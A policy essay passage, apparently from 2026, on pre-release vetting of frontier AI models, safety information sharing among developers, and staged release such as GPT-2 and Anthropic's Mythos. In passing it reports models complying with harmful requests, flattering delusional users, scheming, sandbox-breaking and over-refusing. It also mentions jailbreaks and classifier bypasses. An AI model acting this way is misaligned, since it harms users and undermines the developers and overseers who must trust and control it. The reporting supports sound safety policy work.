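The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August an official said they had finished it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House did not publish the framework, the testing metrics or the date companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. On 10 September, CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

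Three people familiar with the White House vetting policy said it would exempt open-weight models, which are often cheaper than the leading closed ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). Open models don't yet match the best American closed models, so reviewers with little time may reasonably leave them until later. But if an open model ever crossed the NSA's threshold, the framework would exempt it even though its developer couldn't take back the release.

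There is an obvious reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on published questions and an enemy could learn from them what worries the NSA. Neither concern applies to the start date or the rules for choosing trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for trusted partners in October. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, which leaves no qualified outsider to catch the agency's mistakes.

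The federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who do defence work, and they don't depend on developers' money. This partly answers Gottheimer's point about security clearances, because it offers an alternative to both government officials and private testers who can't see secret information.

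Jake Taylor, who established CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Public tests would let outsiders compare developers and repeat the results. They would be poor at testing for secret threats, so a good system would probably need both public and confidential tests.

### Who tests first

US developers have often let UK AISI, the British testing institute, examine new models before release. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until US agencies had tested them. The aim was to make sure American systems were secure first, and a senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government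 review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so British access had not ended altogether.

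Access seems to have improved since. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that he was "very confident" this would continue, though he added that a country that relies on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement being permanent. His announcement doesn't show that Washington withdrew its request, because the request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, Argon is a Google model, and Narayan did not name all the models his scientists had.

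Testing in turn does little harm if the Americans finish quickly. But if the developer has fixed its launch date, the British get only the days that remain, and their institute, which has about eight times CAISI's budget, may not have time to give a second opinion. The problem would grow if other allies also wanted a turn. Governments could test at the same time instead, but the United States would then give up its head start in securing its own systems.

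### What the rules require

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised in the one-page document to set up internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and an internal team to check that the controls work. They also promised to work with independent outside auditors and to create an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to Lidovky.cz's *Trump vytvořil jednotku pro super inteligenci, povede ji šéf tajných služeb Clayton*.

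The Accord is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as release, and risks beyond hacking. But it is weaker in that an auditor may check whether a company follows its own rules without testing a model. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". They seem to have no legal force, and the administration has not assigned a body to enforce them, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump appointed in October, coordinates federal AI policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew whether it would review models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

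On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten further voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies recommend outside auditors and a structured risk assessment before a training run starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This assessment would come much earlier than a release review, but the developer's own leadership decides whether the result is good enough.

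The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is one way for developers to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. They also send a report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to approve the model before it goes on sale, but under the Act the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

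California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and reports from January 2027 and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

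Two bills in Congress would go much further. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the government license independent organisations to assess developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would require NSA reviews of the models it covers.

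| Measure | Who reviews | When | Does it bind? | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Before and after release | Voluntary | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA designates models; federal agencies get access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary | Not under the order |
| White House Accord | Internal teams, outside auditors and an oversight committee | During training and deployment | Voluntary | Only the company itself |
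| EU code and AI Act | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office receives a report | Around entry to the EU market | The code is voluntary, the Act binding | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | No outside review required | Developer reports when it releases a model | Binding | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed independent assessors | Audits that depend on company size | Would bind | The commerce secretary could suspend development in an extreme case |
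| American AI Security Act (bill) | NSA | Before first release and after major changes; 30 days, perhaps 60 | Would bind | Generally yes, until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |

The bills' prospects have improved since the summer but are still not good. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin wants a strong law but thinks supporters might have to weaken a bill until it was of little use. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte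 has not signed on to her changes.

### The case against any gate

Some people oppose any gate on release, whether it is legally required or a voluntary review that is hard for developers to refuse. BGR reports a general fear that the voluntary system will later become mandatory.

The simplest objection to vetting is that it delays release. A month is a long time when several companies are competing for first place, and users have to wait for whatever benefits the model offers. Under the June order, the trusted partners who would use a model to repair security flaws also have to wait, because they get it only after the government has finished with it. Gottheimer's bill would also require a new review after every substantial modification. A developer that made such modifications every two months would have a version under review at least half the time, and possibly all of it.

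Reviewers could reduce the delay by working alongside the developer's own testers, and lawmakers could set deadlines. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the government failed to complete the review in time. That protects the developer from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through. A compulsory review therefore needs enough funding to finish on time, and CAISI's $10 million budget may be too little.

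A second worry is that requiring vetting before release would protect the biggest companies from newcomers. Google can afford lawyers, secure rooms and staff to answer the NSA's questions, and a start-up may not be able to. Trump argues nearly the opposite, that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule could conceivably hurt everyone, but the leaders seem more likely to accept one that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow than to ask for one that would ruin them.

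Lawmakers can reduce much of the burden on small firms through their choice of threshold. The FRONTIER Act would tie a developer's duties to its revenue and resources, which would spare small firms. A threshold based on capability, like the NSA's, still applies to a small firm if its model is powerful enough. That seems right for a safety review, since a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. Public money could cover a small firm's costs.

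Political misuse is the objection with the most evidence behind it. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported that a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Officials who could also hold back the company's next model could put very strong pressure on it. Favouritism is possible too. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration has asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

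The government did not need compulsory vetting to use export controls and contracts against Anthropic, or to get models withheld from the British by request. A vetting law with published criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal might leave officials less room for favours and grudges than they have now. But if the NSA could hold up a release for classified reasons, outsiders would struggle to tell a security objection from a political one.

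The last objection is that American rules slow only American companies while Chinese developers catch up. This applies less to release reviews than to a halt, because a developer can continue its research during the wait, and 30 days is short compared with the six-to-12-month lead that Amodei thinks US models usually have. Gottheimer argues that reviews would help the United States "win the race the right way". But American companies could still lose customers who don't want to wait, because many Chinese models are open-weight and can be downloaded without any American review. Gottheimer's companion bill would ban Chinese models from federal government devices, but private companies could still use them.

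## The case for sharing safety information among developers

After a release review, only the developer, and perhaps a government, knows what is wrong with the model. Other developers may have the same weakness in their own models and learn of it only when somebody exploits it. Supporters of information sharing want developers to tell each other what they find, so that each company doesn't have to discover every danger itself. Sharing doesn't require anyone to stop training or postpone a launch, so companies can accept it more easily than a halt or a compulsory review.

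### What developers could share

Developers could share six kinds of information, and each would affect safety work or the race in its own way.

- Safety methods are ways of making a model safer, such as a training technique that stops it from helping with weapons. If one company has spent a year on a good technique, the others could adopt it in far less time.
- Threat intelligence is knowledge of who is attacking AI companies or misusing their models, and how. A group of criminals that OpenAI bans may open accounts with Google the next day, and Google could look out for them.
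- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. The best known are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.
- Incident reports describe what went wrong during testing or use. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, other developers could check whether their own test systems had a similar way out.
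- Test results show how a model did on safety tests. They also show that somebody ran the tests, so a firm has less reason to suspect that its rival is skipping them.
- Facts about capability can serve as a warning. If one company finds that its model can guide an amateur through a difficult step in growing a virus, the others have time to prepare safeguards. But they also learn how far ahead that company is, which can make them race harder.

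Most of this sharing would reduce the effort that safety work takes, but that doesn't always weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier example of two firms near a launch, the first to launch wins the whole market. If sharing cut their testing from six weeks to two, a firm that skipped it would still launch first and win, so the incentive to skip it would be as strong as before.

Sharing helps more if a short lead is worth less than a long one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two firms launching together earn $500 million each, and that each week of head start moves $80 million from the slower firm to the faster one. Skipping six weeks of tests gains a firm $480 million, more than the $200 million expected cost of an accident. Skipping two weeks gains it only $160 million, so finishing the tests pays better whatever the rival does.

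A firm might still keep a time-saving method to itself. On the same figures, if both firms finish their tests but only one can do so in two weeks, that firm launches four weeks ahead and earns $320 million more than if it had shared the method. A firm that shares a jailbreak gives up no such lead. Developers therefore have good reason to share attacks, but much less reason to share the methods that would shorten everyone's tests the most.

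### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. Sharing is voluntary and limited to the Forum's six members, which excludes xAI and every Chinese developer.

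The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats to the models themselves and "capabilities of concern". It has no separate category for safety methods, as one would expect from the arithmetic above.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a company may use the information it receives, including building better safety tests, repairing its own security holes and training a model to close a known safety gap. Companies may not use the information to improve their products, but the Forum does not explain in the brief how anyone would notice if a company did. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

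Little has been published about how the agreement has been used. Before it, the Frontier Model Forum made sure that researchers at other companies heard about the jailbreaks Anthropic published and OpenAI's reports on threats, which was useful, but the information was already public. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols" since the agreement. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads.

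In its May brief, the Forum claimed that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no example of a safeguard a company had changed and no count of the warnings members had passed on. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a jailbreak would help attackers. But the number of warnings in a year wouldn't help them, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether members use the channel every day or hardly at all.

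Accounts conflict on whether US companies work together against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's to copy some of its abilities cheaply. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, relying on a Bloomberg report, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese distillation. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* claims that US companies are not working together to stop it. Perhaps the companies share too little to count as working together. If they do share, this is weak evidence that they would share as freely when only safety was at stake, because each of them loses customers to copied models.

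### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

The US government has set up its own channel. Executive Order 14409, which also created the voluntary reviews of frontier models, told the Treasury and several security agencies to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse deals with the problem that AI models now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can repair them. If five companies use their models to check the same popular program, its maintainers, who may be volunteers, can receive five reports of the same flaw while other programs go unexamined.

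The order, published in the Federal Register, requires the clearinghouse to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the repairs. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and utilities, take part voluntarily.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. It can't order anyone to repair them. Officials declined to name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). They also had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*).

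In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Treasury launched the software behind the Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse. The software checks reports, removes duplicates and sends those that qualify to the platform CISA already used for disclosing flaws to software makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. The government doesn't seem to have published how many flaws have been reported to it or repaired as a result.

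Gold Eagle handles flaws in browsers and banking systems, so even if it works well, it will do little to make AI models themselves safer. A developer won't learn from it why a rival's model deceived its testers, for example. But it could reduce the damage from a hasty release, since a model that is good at hacking does less harm when defenders have already repaired the flaws it would find.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

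The best-documented case of sharing took place in June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, each ran their own internal tests on models the other had already released. They mostly tested alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rather than dangerous abilities. Each company used the other's public API and relaxed some of the filters on its own models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies exchanged results and then published separate reports on 27 August.

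*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. In the largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 posed as a user and invented difficult situations from 250 starting prompts. The scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 also graded the conversations, usually without being able to see which model it was grading.

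GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated users who wanted bomb recipes or advice on attacking a sporting event, if the models' initial instructions encouraged it. A simple, direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but it refused harmless requests more often, clearly doing so in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models eventually encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional.

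OpenAI (2025) tested the two Claude models in four areas:

| Area | What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Very well; both matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a model's training to refuse withstands attack | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
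| Hallucination | Whether a model makes up facts | They declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and were often wrong when they did answer |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives or pursues hidden aims | Sonnet 4 was among the best, together with o3; Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned at length |

Both companies warned against using these results to rank the models. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and its tools didn't work with o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3. One of OpenAI's tests took attacks that people had found by probing particular models and replayed them against the others, so it may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude. Using Claude as both interviewer and judge could have skewed Anthropic's scores, even if the judge didn't know whose answers it was reading.

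OpenAI found that Anthropic's results broadly matched problems it was already working on, although some of the scenarios were new to it. All six models were already on sale, so the results could only help with later ones, and OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, came out too late to be tested. But the exercise shows that two close rivals can publish unflattering findings about each other's products without a law, a regulator or a lawsuit forcing them to. Each company received a report in return for its own, so neither had to share first.

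Both companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is not clear that they have repeated it. The three schemes differ greatly in how much outsiders can confirm:

| Scheme | What participants say they have shared | What outsiders can check | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Vulnerabilities, jailbreaks, safety protocols | The categories and permitted uses, but no counts or cases | A trial with frontier developers outside the Forum; channels to governments; tools too sensitive to publish |
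| Gold Eagle | Reports of flaws in ordinary software | That the tool exists, but not who takes part or what they have repaired | Faster delivery of confirmed flaws and repairs |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Results on six released models | Two detailed reports | OpenAI mentioned future rounds |

### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

In its May brief, the Forum named aviation and nuclear energy as industries that AI developers could learn from. Companies in both began sharing safety information after accidents that a warning from another company might have prevented.

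In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them. So since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power over them.

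Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, send out an alert if the danger is urgent, and add the report to a public database. In return, the FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. People have submitted more than two million reports, which suggests they trust the arrangement.

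An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting system would have some of the same advantages. Engineers often know about near misses that their employers would rather not discuss, and a neutral body could collect them. But removing names protects people in aviation because thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same aircraft. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a report about a swarm of agents escaping from a test might identify its source even without a name. The FAA can also encourage reports by waiving penalties. The United States has no comparable federal regulator for AI, so an AI reporting system would have less to offer people who come forward.

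The nuclear industry's scheme is closer to the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the problem in time. In March 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not been clearly warned about the Davis-Besse incident. This time part of the reactor core melted. That December the American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

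About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff on loan from other companies' plants, who know from experience what good work looks like. INPO keeps its reports from the public, which makes it easier to be frank, but a plant that does badly still faces consequences. The companies' chief executives learn how each other's plants have done, and the industry's insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

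Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal nuclear regulator learned that operators slept on duty and shut it down in 1987. The possibility that the regulator will step in gives companies a strong reason to listen to their peers first.

Nuclear companies also had little to lose by helping each other. In INPO's early years, most of them sold electricity as local monopolies, so a plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing safety information would show their work to the firms most able to copy it. But Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company, and a serious accident with one developer's model could likewise bring strict laws or a public backlash against all AI developers. They therefore have a selfish reason to want their rivals to be careful,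 though they also want to beat those rivals much more than electricity companies did.

### Objections and replies

Companies' lawyers most often object on the grounds of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain competition. Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it can help firms coordinate, and a court may treat it as evidence that they did. If two developers tell each other that their safety tests will take six more weeks, each learns roughly when the other will launch. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer may advise against sharing anything. Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation.

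But the law hasn't prevented sharing altogether. The Forum's members have exchanged information about vulnerabilities since 2025, under rules that their lawyers consider legal. Doubt about the law probably matters more as cooperation gets closer to the timing of releases. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a coordinated pause as the problem "in its sharpest form". A pause would literally restrain competition, however good the reason for it.

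Members of Congress proposed exemptions in the summer of 2026. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would let companies exchange information in good faith about AI security risks and coordinate strategies for reducing those risks through delay. Allowing such coordination goes well beyond information sharing, because it could legally protect some forms of pacing.

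U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, and Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026. A House version introduced the same day had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker. The Senate bill would give companies an affirmative defence if they were sued for sharing information, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A company would escape liability if it could show that it had probably acted in good faith and only for security. Price-fixing would stay illegal, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a particular arrangement. The bill had not had a recorded vote when PolicyRisk summarised it.

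This seems a sensible compromise, since a blanket exemption would let the largest developers call almost any deal between them a safety measure. But a company would still have to go to court to use the defence, so the most cautious lawyers might not change their advice.

Liability is a related worry. If a developer warns its rivals about a weakness and somebody later exploits it, the warning becomes evidence that the developer knew. The Forum argues in its May brief that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, and that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a legal duty to report. NASA's system supports this argument. But the Forum represents the companies that reporting laws would bind, and narrow reporting duties would suit them whether or not the argument is right. The FAA's bargain also excludes accidents and deliberate violations. A fair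 AI version would need similar exceptions so that companies couldn't escape blame for serious harm just by disclosing it first.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already offered some protection for sharing information about software flaws. But according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, Congress had authorised the Act's main protections only until 30 September 2026, less than three months after Gold Eagle began. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies thinking of joining such schemes to consider how each handles liability and confidentiality.

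Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to sharing some kinds of information than others. A rival can learn very little from a jailbreak about how a company builds its models, but may learn a great deal from a training method. Safety methods can also be commercially valuable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training, partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots. The Forum's rule that companies may use shared information only for safety can't fully solve this, because an engineer who has read about a method can't forget it when she moves to a product team. Sharing privately still carries less commercial risk than publishing. The contributor who pointed out that the Forum's agreement isn't public also suggests this.

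Shared findings can also reach the wrong people. A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, and each company that holds a copy gives them another place to steal it from. Developers can limit the risk by sharing with few recipients and fixing the weakness before they describe it widely, as software companies often do. But limiting recipients leaves out developers who may need the warning most, such as a start-up with three safety researchers. Those developers could receive a less sensitive version that describes the type of attack without the exact wording. The Forum's plan to include other frontier developers would test whether it can safely share with more companies.

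Finally, a developer in a voluntary scheme could read every warning from its rivals, report nothing and spend the time it saved on its next model. With only six members, the others would probably notice and could stop sharing with it. They might still share some kinds of information with it, since a firm that passes on a jailbreak loses little and gains some protection from an accident elsewhere. But they won't give a free rider a method that puts them four weeks ahead. Getting companies to share those methods would probably take outside pressure of the kind INPO had, such as an insurer that charges secretive firms more or a regulator that can require them to contribute.

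## The case for staged release

Banks, hospitals and browser makers also need warning of what a new model can do, but the channels between developers mostly leave them out. Staged release can give some of them the model itself before the public gets it.

### What a small first release can do

Suppose that a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 conversations (the figures are invented). Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If selected customers then hold a million conversations, they will see the fault about ten times, and the developer can repair it before releasing the model more widely. If the developer had released the model straight to the public, at 100 million conversations a day, it would have done harm about 1,000 times on the first day.

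Staged release works only for faults that the first users are likely to run into. A bank's security team won't try to trick the model into explaining nerve agents, so even if the first stage passes without problems, the developer learns little about how the safeguards will hold up against people who do.

Staged release also gives defenders time to prepare. A browser maker that gets a model months early can repair flaws before attackers find them with a similar one. This argument suits cybersecurity unusually well because one update can protect every user. Early access to a model that could help design a biological virus would do less for a hospital, which has no equivalent way to protect all its patients at once.

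Staging takes four main forms:

- The developer publishes smaller, less capable versions first and the full model last.
- Selected users get the full model first.
- The public gets the model without its most dangerous functions, which the developer reserves for approved users.
- The developer sells one model under two levels of safeguards, strict for everybody and looser for customers it has checked.

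### GPT-2, the first test case

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI held it back because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a version with 124 million parameters, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million on 20 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019). The full model came out on 5 November, almost nine months after the first.

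MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model and adopted a "staged release" only in May. Between stages, the company watched for misuse and had outside partners study the models. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to publish the largest one.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text generated by GPT-2. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

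Some AI researchers called the delay a smart precaution, and others called it a publicity stunt. A more damaging criticism is that the delay stopped working before it ended, because in August two recent Brown University graduates rebuilt the full-size model and put it online. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but it kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI also could not recall weights it had published, so if the 774-million-parameter version had caused trouble, it could only have withheld the next one.

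GPT-2's staged release showed that a developer can pause between stages to assess the effects so far, and that the time gained depends on how quickly others build comparable models. It can't show whether staging prevents harm, because GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing.

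Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had received the model several weeks earlier.

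On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It chose them by how much damage a successful attack on their code could do, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. They reportedly included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

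Defenders used the model to find many software flaws. Anthropic's finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mozilla's technology chief said Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

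Repairing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted only 97 confirmed repairs, or 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. These figures cover open-source projects, so they don't show how many flaws Apple or Microsoft repaired in their own products.

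Outsiders have also questioned the findings. Claude scored their severity. VulnCheck, a security company, describes one set of reports that included three false alarms, a harmless bug and a single confirmed vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. In its May update, Anthropic in effect replied that releasing details would put users at risk until the patches had spread. That is a good reason to wait, but waiting prevented outsiders from checking the programme's main claims when it mattered most.

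Members of a private Discord group got around the restriction and into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which relies on Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials. The group guessed the model's online location with help from data that had leaked from Mercor, an AI recruitment firm. They reportedly used the model to build simple websites and attacked nobody. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. No harm is known to have resulted, but a criminal with the same credentials could also have got in.

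### One model, two names

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations for about two months. In June it released the model's successor under two names. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners, while Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter safeguards, went on general sale.

Fable's safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests. In version 5.2, released on 9 November, they block most biology research and tasks such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing.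 Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, the company has learned from use how to block fewer harmless requests, and such learning is one purpose of staged release.

However, the split depends on the classifiers, because anyone who gets past them has Mythos at Fable's price. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough to put Mythos-level abilities on general sale. Fable 5 went on sale the same month. Researchers soon found ways round its safeguards, and the June export restrictions followed. Two months with hand-picked partners hadn't shown whether the safeguards would hold, and the partners had little reason to try to break them.

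The export order also showed how little control partners have over their access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

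Since 6 October security teams have applied for access through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, and Glasswing's members have moved into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

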